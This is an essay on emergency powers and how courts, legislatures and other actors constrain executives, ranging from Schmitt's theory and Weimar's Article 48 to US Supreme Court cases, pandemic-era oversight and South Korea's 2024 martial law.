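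The committee narrowed control less than the decree suggests, because Stalin already dominated the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, and had ordered the execution of several of its members. His colleagues may have had one chance to act against him, when they went to propose the committee at the country house where he had withdrawn after the Germans took Minsk. Anastas Mikoyan, one of the visitors, later recalled that Stalin seemed to expect arrest, though historians treat that recollection with caution. The visitors asked him to lead the committee.

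### Roosevelt's deadline

In September 1942, Franklin Roosevelt told Congress what would happen if it refused him, rather than bypassing it. A law he had signed that January in practice barred ceilings on farm prices until they averaged 116% of "parity," the level that the government considered fair given farmers' costs. Roosevelt (1942), in *President Franklin D. Roosevelt Message to Congress*, reported that the prices of exempt foods were rising by 3.25% a month, which would add nearly half to their price in a year. He said he could not hold down wages while food prices rose like this.

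He asked Congress to change the law by October 1. If it did not, he wrote, "I shall accept the responsibility, and I will act." In effect he was threatening to override a limit in a statute. He claimed powers under the Constitution and acts of Congress but did not name a provision, and he said he had considered acting without consulting Congress further. He also promised that his powers would "automatically revert to the people" when the war was won, but he did not explain how.

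Congress moved quickly, and two weeks later the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Stabilisation in America* (1942) that a Senate committee had approved practically everything Roosevelt wanted. The Stabilization Act became law on October 2, a day after his deadline. It directed the president to hold prices, wages and salaries, as far as practicable, at their levels of September 15, and it allowed ceilings on farm products at parity or a recent price. The act set these powers to expire in June 1944, a date Congress later extended, and let Congress end them earlier by a vote that the president could not veto.

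Formally, as many people had to agree to the act as to any other statute, but their agreement meant less than usual because members who voted no could expect Roosevelt to control prices anyway, without the limits a statute would impose. Nobody knows whether he could have carried out that threat. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable claim of presidential power in 1952, after Harry Truman seized the steel mills. Congress also kept some power to resist him. When Roosevelt used the new act to cap salaries at $25,000 after tax, Congress repealed the cap the following spring.

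### How production boards controlled private industry

Modern wars also need factories, most of which belong to private companies. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board. He gave the final say over its decisions to its chairman, Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. The other members only advised him.

The board seldom needed to take over a factory because it controlled the supplies factories needed. It attached priority ratings to orders, and suppliers had to fill highly rated orders first, even if they had promised the same goods to another customer. It could also forbid products. In February 1942 it stopped civilian car production, and the carmakers turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines.

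Ratings alone soon failed, because the military gave high ratings to more orders than the country had metal to fill. From 1943 the board divided up the supply of steel, copper and aluminum. Officials estimated how much of each metal would be available in the next quarter and gave shares to the army, the navy and other agencies. The agencies passed allotments to their main contractors, who passed them to their own suppliers. A company with no allotment could not get steel at any price. If, for example, the agencies asked for 20 million tons of steel and the mills could make only 15 million, a few officials in Washington decided which programs would go without the other 5 million.

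The same method had worked in the First World War with much less legal authority. Bernard Baruch, who led the War Industries Board in 1918, recalled telling carmakers who resisted cuts that he would stop their coal and rail deliveries, and they gave in.

Nelson's control had limits. The army and navy still signed their own contracts, and company managers ran the plants. In 1942 the board's economists calculated that the military's production goals were impossible, but the general in charge of army supply dismissed their work. The military chiefs eventually cut the program for 1943 from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. A few officials could decide where the steel went, but they could not increase the supply simply by ordering it, and they relied on other people to tell them how much there was.

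### Who could remove them, and who had to obey?

The size of the group is a poor guide to how easily others could challenge or remove a leader. Churchill and Stalin each began with a committee of five, but Churchill's colleagues could argue with him for three days and the Commons could dismiss him. Britain replaced a prime minister in the middle of each world war, both times because the war was going badly. Germany kept Hindenburg and Ludendorff through the decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare and did not remove Ludendorff until the war was lost. Lincoln fell between these cases because he had a fixed term but had to face the voters in 1864, and that August he privately expected to lose.

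All of these leaders also depended on people who had no vote in the decision. Lincoln alone decided to call up the militia, but the states had to supply the men. He told Congress in July that Delaware was the only slave state that had provided a regiment through its regular state organization. Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Arkansas joined the rebellion after the call. In the Merryman case, the soldiers at the fort helped Lincoln by obeying their general instead of the chief justice.

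In late October 1918 German naval commanders planned a last battle against the British fleet. Sailors refused to put to sea, the mutiny spread from the ports to the cities, and within two weeks the emperor had lost his throne. Stalin relied more on force, but he still needed thousands of men who were willing to fire on their own side. In July 1942 he ordered his armies to place armed units behind unreliable divisions to shoot soldiers who panicked and fled.

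## Was Carl Schmitt right that law cannot govern the exception?

Lincoln asked Congress whether he should let all the laws but one go unexecuted to avoid breaking that one. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) took a similar idea much further. He held that some situations, which he called the exception, are so extreme that no existing rule can determine what should be done, and somebody must decide without the help of law. Schmitt later became a Nazi, but his theory is still a leading challenge to anyone who hopes to keep emergency power within legal limits.

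### Schmitt's argument, step by step

Schmitt developed the theory in the early years of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that lasted from 1919 to 1933. Its main steps appear in *Political Theology* (1922):

1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation. A rule that every prisoner must see a judge within a day, for example, assumes that the courts are open and the police can reach them. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos," Schmitt wrote.
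2. Nobody can write a rule that lists every extreme case in advance, or that says what it will take to end one. At most, a constitution can name the person who may act.
3. Somebody must therefore decide that a case is extreme and also decide what to do about it, including whether to suspend the constitution. No rule settles either decision.
4. Whoever makes these decisions is sovereign, meaning that he holds the highest authority in the state. The book opens with this conclusion: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception."

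Schmitt concluded that every legal order ultimately rests on a decision, because rules work only after someone has secured the normal conditions they need. He reserved the word "exception" for cases of unlimited authority, in which the state suspends the whole existing order. He did not think most emergencies met that standard, and he noted that many emergency decrees and police measures do not.

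A year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt had distinguished two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator suspends parts of the constitution to save it, as the early Roman dictators were supposed to do. A sovereign dictator uses the crisis to abolish the constitution and prepare the way for a new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, his main example of sovereign dictatorship was revolutionary France, whose governments ruled the French by force while claiming to act in their name.

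The difference depends on what the dictator intends and eventually does, so people living through a crisis may be unable to tell which kind of dictator they have. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus points out in *The Constitution of Law* that Schmitt himself seems to have doubted that the distinction could work in practice.

### Article 48 and the end of Weimar

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take "necessary measures" when public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use troops and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, which protected personal liberty, the home, private mail, speech, assembly, association and property. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign his orders. The president also had to inform the Reichstag, the German parliament, which could cancel any measure by majority vote. A further statute was supposed to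 settle the details. The Reichstag adopted a resolution about it in 1930, according to Reichstagsprotokolle's *Ausnahmezustand*, an index of its proceedings, but never passed the statute.

Most constitutional lawyers thought the president could set aside only the seven listed rights. Schmitt disagreed. According to George Schwab's introduction to *Political Theology*, he showed that different committees had drafted the two key sentences, and argued that the list limited only which rights the president could suspend, leaving him free to take any other measure he found necessary. Schmitt still classed this power as commissarial because the president could not abolish the constitution. He also saw that much depended on the Reichstag's right to cancel the president's measures, since without any check the article would grant unlimited power.

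Presidents used the article often from the start. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923, along with six enabling acts, statutes that let a cabinet make laws itself. But the first president, Friedrich Ebert, generally acted with the Reichstag's cooperation.

In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning got around the Reichstag's power to cancel emergency decrees. *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology by Weimarer Republik, reports that on July 16 the Reichstag rejected his plan to cover the budget deficit, by 256 votes to 193, and he had a modified version issued as an emergency decree. Two days later the Reichstag canceled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Brüning then had President Paul von Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag, and the government issued another version by decree.

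The constitution also let the president dissolve the Reichstag, with up to 60 days before a new election, so members who voted to cancel a decree risked losing their seats. In the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who had moved to cancel the decree in July, then tolerated Brüning's government because they feared what might replace it.

| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
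|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency decrees under Article 48 | 5 | 44 | 60 |
| Laws passed by the Reichstag | 98 | 34 | 5 |
| Days the Reichstag sat | 94 | 41 | 13 |

In 1930 the Reichstag passed about twenty laws for every emergency decree. Two years later there were twelve decrees for every law.

On July 20, 1932, Germany's new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an Article 48 decree to remove the government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germany's people lived. He cited street violence between Nazis and Communists, although his government had recently lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force. Lars Vinx writes in *The Guardian of the Constitution* that Papen's real aim was to take Prussia away from the Social Democrats.

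Prussia sued in a special court at Leipzig that handled disputes between the states and the national government. Schmitt, one of the government's lawyers, argued that judges should not review the substance of the president's decree. In October the court ruled that Prussia had broken no duty and that the government could not permanently remove its ministers. But it let Papen's officials keep control of the administration and police for the time being. When Hitler became chancellor three months later, his associate Hermann Göring took control of both.

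On February 27, 1933, a fire damaged the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended all seven of the rights that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend. The police arrested thousands of opponents, above all Communists. On March 23 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94, with SA men in the hall and the Communist members in custody or in hiding. Morsey regards the fire decree as the regime's real constitution, because it began a permanent state of emergency. The Enabling Act added the formal legality that the Nazis wanted.

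Weimar's collapse partly supports Schmitt. He warned in 1932 that a party hostile to the constitution could win power legally and then stop its rivals from ever competing again. He wanted the president to keep such parties out. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority in the Reichstag, so its power to cancel decrees depended on parties that wanted to end the republic.

But Schmitt's remedy failed too. He trusted President Hindenburg to protect the constitution. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag when it voted to revoke his emergency decrees, and he later appointed Hitler chancellor and signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. Weimar's rules also had specific faults that other rules could correct. West Germany's 1949 constitution gave the president little power and let parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor.

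### What does Schmitt's Nazi record show?

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and became one of the regime's leading lawyers. In 1934 he published a defense of Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. He also worked to purge Jewish influence from German law. His opponent Hans Kelsen came from a Jewish family, and the Nazis removed him from the University of Cologne. Schmitt was the only member of the law faculty who refused to sign a letter supporting Kelsen. He lost most of his influence in 1936, after rivals attacked him as an opportunist, and he never repented.

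Scholars disagree about why Schmitt supported the Nazis. Schwab and others sympathetic to him separate his earlier work from his later conduct, which some of them attribute to ambition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others have made a strong case that his hostility to liberalism and his antisemitism disposed him to support the Nazis.

None of this refutes the claim that rules cannot foresee every crisis, which Hamilton had also made. But the record does expose a gap in Schmitt's theory. If the sovereign is whoever can in fact suspend the law, a lawyer who accepts the theory has no legal ground for objecting when Hitler suspends it, and no legal standard for distinguishing a leader who is rescuing a constitution from one who is using the crisis to destroy it.

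### Kelsen on who should guard the constitution

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, had helped design Austria's constitutional court and served on it. He argued in 1929 that Germany needed a similar court, with the power to annul unconstitutional laws and government actions. In his view, a legislature that passes a statute is applying the constitution, just as a judge who decides a case is applying a statute. The legislature differs from the judge only in having more freedom. If courts can check whether officials have obeyed a statute, they can also check whether legislators and ministers have obeyed the constitution. Without that check, Kelsen thought, the constitution would not be fully binding.

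Górnisiewicz (2021), in *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution*, sets out Schmitt's reply. Schmitt argued that constitutions are often vague because they are compromises between opponents, so a court that settles their meaning is making political decisions. He also argued that courts are slow and usually act after the event. He wanted the president to guard the constitution because the president could act at once and the whole people had elected him.

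Kelsen answered in 1931 with the old principle that "no person ought to be judge in his own cause," since the most pressing constitutional disputes in Germany were about the president's use of Article 48. He also doubted that an elected president would be neutral, since he needed the backing of a party or group of parties to win office. Judges already deal with vagueness every day. Schmitt himself had argued in 1912 that even ordinary judgments contain an element of pure decision, so he could hardly object that constitutional judges make decisions too.

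Kelsen made the stronger case in this exchange about who should review emergency measures, but he said less about what happens when a government ignores the reviewer. The president was responsible for enforcing the Leipzig court's judgments, and Kelsen blamed the weak ruling on Prussia partly on the judges' deference to him. The New Rambler's *Guarding the Guardians*, a review of the debate, points out that constitutions do not enforce themselves. A stronger court might still have made a difference. Dyzenhaus, whom Górnisiewicz quotes, thinks that a ruling against Papen would have stripped his takeover of its appearance of legality and made Hitler's later rise look more dubious too.

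### Dyzenhaus and Scheuerman on law in an emergency

Dyzenhaus argues that judges can find limits on emergency power even when a statute does not spell them out. One of his examples is Albie Sachs, an anti-apartheid lawyer whom the South African police detained in the 1960s under a law that let them hold people for up to 90 days for interrogation. The law did not mention the conditions of detention. Two judges ruled that the police could not keep books from Sachs, because that would punish a man whom no court had convicted. The country's highest court reversed them, reasoning that the legislature had meant to put psychological pressure on detainees to talk.

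All these judges interpreted the same statute during the same emergency. The first two filled a gap in it by applying a basic legal principle, while the higher court filled it in favor of the police. In Dyzenhaus's view, the higher court's decision encouraged the security forces to believe they could torture detainees with impunity.

He distinguishes the rule of law, which requires governments to respect such principles, from rule by law, which requires only that a statute permit what they do. In a legal black hole, no legal limits apply. In a grey hole, some limits exist, but they are too weak to stop the government from doing much as it likes. He thinks grey holes can be worse, because judges who approve of them make arbitrary power look lawful. He reads the Supreme Court's 1944 decision on the exclusion of Japanese Americans this way. He argues that judges who cannot enforce the rule of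 law should say so openly.

Dyzenhaus concedes that judges' record in emergencies is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous." His cases show that law can supply limits, but that judges often decline to use them.

The political theorist William Scheuerman traces Schmitt's mistake to an exaggerated view of how vague law is. Schmitt noticed that rules leave judges some freedom in hard cases, and he took this to mean that rules settle very little. In 1933 he argued that race could supply the missing certainty, because judges of the same stock as the people would apply vague laws in the right spirit. Scheuerman thinks this ties Schmitt's legal theory directly to his Nazism. The link is strongest for Schmitt's general doubts about legal rules. Someone could reject those doubts and still worry about how law would handle a crisis nobody foresaw.

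### Must one person decide without review?

Schmitt was right that law cannot dictate the answer to every crisis in advance. But that is far from enough to support his third step, that one person must decide and no one else may review the decision.

Even if every rule fails in some emergency, at least some rules may still hold in any given one. An earthquake can make it impossible to bring prisoners before a judge within a day, but their guards can still obey a ban on torture. Lawmakers can forbid some responses without knowing what the emergency will be.

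Laws can also specify who must agree to the use of emergency powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modern legal systems contain rules of competence, which determine who may interpret and apply other rules. A constitution can require one body to declare an emergency and another to run the response, without describing the emergency. Rome separated these jobs by having a consul name the dictator.

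Schmitt rejected this kind of division. He followed the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who thought it absurd that a prince should have to consult a senate before setting aside a law, because the two would then take turns ruling. But this argument assumes that final authority cannot be shared, which is what Schmitt needs to prove. A group can reach a decision in an emergency, as the British War Cabinet did in 1940 after arguing for three days about peace talks.

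Review of emergency action does not require a list of every extreme case. A court can judge a surgeon's emergency operation by asking what a competent surgeon would have done, even though no statute describes that operation. Judges or legislators can likewise ask whether a danger was real and whether a milder measure would have met it. Owens and Pelizzo, in a comparative study of executive power, discuss Schmitt alongside the English jurist A. V. Dicey, who accepted that ministers must sometimes break the law. Dicey expected them to ask Parliament afterwards for an act of indemnity, a statute that protects them from punishment. Parliament could refuse, so ministers who broke the law risked punishment.

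Schmitt could reply that whoever makes the final decision, even a court, is the true sovereign. His definition would survive, but it would no longer show that the president should be sovereign, since a court or a legislature could be.

Schmitt is more persuasive about what law can achieve in practice. Taney's ruling did not free Merryman, because the army had more force than the court. Some decisions also cannot be reversed, and a warning of minutes may leave time for only one person to act. But Lincoln's success in ignoring Taney does not show that Taney had no law to apply. Schmitt's strongest examples are also rare, and, as Dyzenhaus explains, he gave the sovereign the same role in smaller, local emergencies, where courts and parliaments can usually keep working.

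### Agamben: has the exception become normal?

After September 11, 2001, many scholars returned to Schmitt. According to the political scientist Austin Sarat, most of them saw a stark choice between letting the government respond to the emergency and keeping strictly to the rule of law.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* (2003) that the exception was becoming the normal way of governing, even in democracies. He traced the change to the First World War, when parliaments gave governments wide powers to rule by decree. His main recent example was the American detention of terrorism suspects, who had the rights of neither prisoners of war nor people charged with crimes.

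Agamben also described the exception differently from Schmitt. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006), an essay on Agamben's book, quotes his view that the exception is "neither internal nor external to the juridical order." He meant that governments use law to create a space where law does not apply. Dyzenhaus reads Schmitt as saying that such a space was always there and that a crisis only revealed it.

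Agamben was right that emergency measures can become routine, as Weimar's decrees did. But he grouped together measures as different as Italy's emergency decrees, which lapse without parliament's approval, and indefinite detention. Even the detainees at the American base at Guantánamo Bay later won the right to challenge their detention in court. Governments also often gain lasting power without suspending any law. In a foreword to *Political Theology*, Tracy Strong cites Scheuerman's point that American statutes already contain enough open-ended emergency powers to give the executive a free hand.

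Another weakness is that someone who expects every emergency to be a pretext will find it hard to recognize a real one. In late February 2020, Agamben wrote that Italy's first COVID-19 restrictions were a response to an invented epidemic. By the end of 2022, Italy had recorded more than 180,000 deaths from the disease.

### Posner and Vermeule: are executives bound only by politics?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of Schmitt's description but find it less alarming. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they argue that courts and legislatures can no longer do much to restrain a modern president. Legislators react too late and know too little, so they pass broad statutes and leave the details to the executive. Judges then defer to the executive. Politics is the main restraint on presidents, because they need public support and want to win elections.

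The financial crisis of 2008 was one of their main cases. In September the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. The House of Representatives voted no, stock prices plunged, and the House approved a longer version four days later. The Treasury then used much of the money to buy shares in banks, and some of it to rescue carmakers. Congress added conditions and oversight but left the main choices to the executive.

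Posner and Vermeule add that presidents have reasons to limit themselves. A president whom the public distrusts may find it hard to act even when action is needed. He can earn trust by appointing members of the other party or letting independent investigators examine his conduct.

Vermeule also answered Dyzenhaus in a 2009 article. He pointed out that American administrative law contains black holes by design, such as an exemption for military authority exercised in the field in wartime. It also contains grey holes, because judges apply flexible standards such as "reasonable" more leniently in a crisis. He considered both unavoidable. Dyzenhaus's evidence suggests that judges partly choose how leniently to apply a standard, as the two rulings on Sachs illustrate.

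In a 2012 reply to *The Executive Unbound*, Richard Pildes, another American law professor, argued that obeying the law is one of the best ways for a president to earn trust. Voters and officials often use legality to judge whether a president is acting in good faith, so breaking the law hurts a president politically. If so, law and politics are not really rival explanations of what restrains a president. The law also fixes the dates of the elections on which Posner and Vermeule rely.

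Law sometimes stops presidents from doing what they openly want. After taking office in 2009, Barack Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo to be closed within a year. Congress barred him from spending money to move the detainees to the United States, and the prison was still open when he left office eight years later.

Political limits also protect some people much better than others. The law professor Cass Sunstein, whose work Dyzenhaus discusses, notes that a government loses little political support when it takes liberty from a selected group. Roosevelt won reelection in 1944 while tens of thousands of Japanese Americans were still in camps.

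## How often do courts and legislatures stop an emergency government?

No one has counted every emergency measure and every attempt to stop one, so the overall success rate is unknown. Posner and Vermeule would expect it to be low. In the best-known American cases, judges have ruled against presidents more often than that view implies, but some rulings took years.

### Korematsu and the steel seizure

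In 1942 a court convicted Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, of staying in his area after the army ordered people of Japanese ancestry to leave. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three in December 1944, two years and ten months after Roosevelt signed the order authorizing the removals. The day before the decision, the army had announced that most of the excluded people could return, so even a ruling for Korematsu would have come too late to prevent their detention.

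Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that a military order ends with the emergency, but once judges have found it constitutional, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official who can plausibly claim an urgent need. He thought judges should not have helped the army by convicting Korematsu, but he did not think they should have tried to stop it.

A federal judge threw out the conviction in the 1980s, and in 1988 Congress apologized for the detentions and approved compensation. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided" in an opinion upholding Donald Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Two dissenters thought he was repeating the earlier Court's mistake.

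Judges moved much faster in 1952, during the Korean War. On April 8, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. He said a stoppage would endanger the troops, and he relied on inherent presidential power because no statute clearly allowed the seizure. The companies' lawyers went to a judge that night. The Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the court of appeals and ruled against Truman, six to three, on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills at once, and the union struck for 53 days without the military disaster that officials had feared.

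Jackson voted with the majority in this case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judges still use the test in his separate opinion, which compares what the president did with what Congress wanted:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight," where the outcome may depend on circumstances.
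- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb."

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against the will of Congress, because legislators had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and had decided not to. His test therefore limits a president most when Congress has already refused the power, less when Congress has been silent, and very little when a frightened Congress has agreed.

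### Guantánamo

George W. Bush's administration brought the first prisoners to Guantánamo Bay in January 2002, arguing that American judges had no power to hear cases from foreigners held at a base in Cuba. In June 2004, the Supreme Court ruled in *Rasul v. Bush* that federal judges could hear them. The same day, it ruled in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* that the government could hold Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, as an enemy fighter, but had to give him a fair chance to dispute the accusation. Officials sent Hamdi to Saudi Arabia a few months later and never held the hearing.

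In June 2006 the Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the military commissions Bush had created by order in November 2001 broke rules that Congress had set for military trials. Congress responded by authorizing commissions in a new statute, which also barred foreign prisoners at Guantánamo from asking for habeas corpus. The Court struck down that bar in *Boumediene v. Bush*, five to four, in June 2008.

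By then, six years and five months had passed since the first prisoners arrived. The military held roughly 780 men there over the years, and about 500 of them had already left, nearly all because the executive chose to send them elsewhere. Bush lost all four cases at least in part, but the prison stayed open.

### The emergency tariffs of 2025

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) lists rates including 34% for China, 20% for the European Union and 46% for Vietnam. Trump declared the country's long-standing trade deficits a national emergency and invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block or regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. IEEPA does not mention tariffs,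 and Goitein notes that no earlier president had used it to impose them.

Two trial courts and an appeals court ruled against the tariffs in 2025. But these courts paused their own decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so importers kept paying while the case continued. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Two of the six justices in the majority were Trump appointees. By then, the tariffs announced on April 2, 2025, had lasted about ten and a half months.

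The six justices in the majority disagreed about why, Reason (2026) reported. Roberts wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes." That doctrine requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for a measure of great importance. Only two of the other five joined his opinion in full, and the remaining three wrote separately, so it is unclear whether the same majority would read other emergency statutes as strictly.

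Trump turned to other statutes. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, reports that Trump first imposed a 10% worldwide tariff under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law. Section 122 tariffs can last only 150 days unless Congress extends them, so these were due to expire on July 24. Trump's officials were preparing replacements under Section 301 of the same law, which requires a finding that a country trades unfairly. In mid-July he used Section 301 to put a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods, and trade lawyers expected him to restore much of the old tariff system the same way.

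The ruling still had real effects. The government had processed nearly $100 billion in refunds by early August, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?* (2026). The replacement tariffs also needed a deadline or a formal finding, whereas Trump had used IEEPA to set rates for most of the world in a single day. But he did not have to end the emergencies he had declared. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes that he dropped tariffs on countries supplying oil to Cuba but kept the national emergency over Cuba, which left IEEPA's other powers available to him.

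Apart from a brief interruption in the steel case, each of the main measures stayed in force while the lawsuits continued.

| Measure | Began | Supreme Court ruling | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans | February 1942 | December 1944 | 2 years 10 months | Upheld |
| Seizure of the steel mills | April 1952 | June 1952 | 55 days | Struck down |
| Detention at Guantánamo without access to a court | January 2002 | June 2004 | 2 years 5 months | Prisoners could sue under existing statutes |
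| The same detention, after Congress barred the prisoners' cases | January 2002 | June 2008 | 6 years 5 months | Prisoners had a constitutional right to sue |
| IEEPA tariffs on most countries | April 2025 | February 2026 | 10½ months | Struck down |

The companies won sooner than the prisoners did. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation offers some reasons. Well-funded domestic companies can pay for a major case, as the AI company Anthropic could in its litigation with the Pentagon. They can also use constitutional arguments unavailable to foreigners with few ties to the United States. Judges also tend to worry more about presidential power when a president uses it at home. The last two reasons do not explain Korematsu's loss, because he was a citizen living in California.

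### Does war make the Supreme Court more deferential?

Famous cases are a poor sample because writers can pick the ones that suit them, citing *Korematsu* to show that judges give way in wartime or *Youngstown* to show that they resist. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tried to settle the matter in *The Supreme Court During Crisis* by examining every civil rights and liberties case the Court decided after hearing argument in its 1941 to 2001 terms.

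The 3,344 cases included disputes about free speech, discrimination and criminal trials. About 23% came before the Court during the Second World War or the wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Persian Gulf and Afghanistan. Only 62 arose from a war itself, such as those about the draft or war protests.

Simply comparing wartime with peacetime decisions could mislead, because the Court might happen to be liberal during one war and conservative during another. The researchers therefore used matching, which pairs wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in other ways, including how liberal the Court was, how the lower court had ruled, how important the case was and when the justices decided it. They attributed the remaining difference in results to war.

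*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, by Epstein and colleagues, found that during wars, people claiming a violation of their rights were about ten percentage points less likely to win cases unrelated to the war. The paper puts their average success rate since 1953 at 49%, so a ten-point fall means losing about one in five of the cases they would otherwise have won.

Among cases that came out of a war, the researchers found no detectable difference between those the Court heard during the war and those it heard afterwards. They suggest that justices in these cases ask whether Congress authorized what the executive did, rather than weighing liberty against security. That explanation fits *Youngstown* and *Hamdan*. It also fits the case of Mitsuye Endo, a detained citizen whose loyalty the government did not dispute. On the same day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court held that officials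 had no authority to keep detaining her, and avoided the constitutional question.

The result for cases unrelated to war rests on far more evidence than the result for war cases, but it varied by war, with a consistent effect in the Second World War and almost none in the Vietnam War. With only 62 war cases, a real effect could easily have been missed. Finding no difference between wartime and the following peace also does not show that the justices resisted presidents, since they may have been equally deferential in both periods. In cases involving the federal government between 1933 and 2007, justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars than in peacetime.

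Levey (2013) found that the U.S. Supreme Court also changed only briefly after September 11, becoming more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases in its 2001 and 2002 terms. These results all come from one court, which chooses most of its own cases and whose members serve for life. They leave out people who never sued, and they are a weak guide to countries where a government can easily replace its judges.

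### How often did anyone check governments during the pandemic?

COVID-19 made a wider comparison possible because nearly every government faced the same emergency at once. In *The Bound Executive*, the law professors Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed 106 countries during the first months of the pandemic. In 82% of them, they found at least one of three checks: courts that reviewed emergency measures, legislatures that oversaw the response or passed new laws for it, and regional or local governments that pushed back against the national government.

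| Who checked the national executive | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 52% | 68% | 30% |
| Courts | 41% | 55% | 27% |
| Regional or local governments | 34% | 40% | 28% |

Some courts required the legislature to approve emergency measures. *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic* (Arnhart, 2020) describes two examples. Kosovo's constitutional court ruled that the government could not restrict people's movement by decree without the legislature's approval. Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a statute to keep tracking infected people through their phones. The Israeli parliament passed one that summer, and the tracking resumed with the legislators' approval as well as the government's. Courts in other countries ruled on what the government could restrict. Germany's constitutional court, for example, ruled that the government could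 not forbid gatherings at which people kept a safe distance.

These findings count against Schmitt's view that a serious emergency leaves the executive without legal limits. But a check in this survey could be weak, since a legislature can take part without restraining the executive. In March 2020, for example, Hungary's parliament passed a law letting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán govern by decree with no end date. The figures for autocracies need particular caution, because judges and legislators there often depend on the ruler they are supposed to check. On the other hand, the six democracies without a recorded check included Australia and Switzerland, where few people would say democracy had collapsed.

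*Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* raises a different objection, that local governments also have executive power and can abuse it. American governors who ignored Trump's claim to have the final say over lockdowns limited his power, but they also used a great deal of their own. A federal judge then stopped Kentucky from banning socially distanced religious gatherings.

Other surveys found larger gaps in oversight. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), a British public body that supports parliaments, helped track legislatures in 65 countries. Cheeseman and Gordon report that almost a third of them had no direct oversight of the government's first response to the pandemic, between March 1 and May 1, 2020. Some of these legislatures had already been weak, and others lacked the technology to work remotely. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021)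 found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Many also issued executive decrees instead of declaring a state of emergency, which can let a government avoid the limits that come with a declaration.

Ginsburg and Versteeg think a security crisis leaves the executive freer than a pandemic does, because the national government holds more of the information and the means of acting. A pandemic moves fairly slowly, local officials hold much of the information, and the national government needs those officials to carry out its orders.

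### South Korea's six hours of martial law

At about 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces." Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly and had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials. Before the announcement, Yoon met some of his ministers for about five minutes, and several objected.

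Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all the National Assembly's members (151) demand it. He cannot veto the demand or dissolve the Assembly the way Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in 1930. Ending martial law therefore depended largely on whether 151 members could get into the Assembly building to vote.

Lee Jae-myung, the main opposition leader, broadcast his journey to the Assembly from his phone and asked the public to come. By 11:00 police were blocking the gates, and the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over a fence. The martial law commander banned all political activity from 11:00, including the Assembly's. Police let members through for about half an hour, then closed the gates again at around 11:37. Helicopters carrying special forces landed at about 11:48. The helicopters were late because the officers controlling the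 airspace over central Seoul had withheld permission to fly.

Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building at around 12:30 a.m. Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. Members opened the session at about 12:47 and voted 190 to 0 at about 1:01 to demand an end to martial law. Eighteen of the 190 came from Yoon's party. Soldiers soon began to leave the building. Yoon said nothing in public for more than three hours, then announced at about 4:27 that he would lift martial law. His cabinet approved the decision minutes later.

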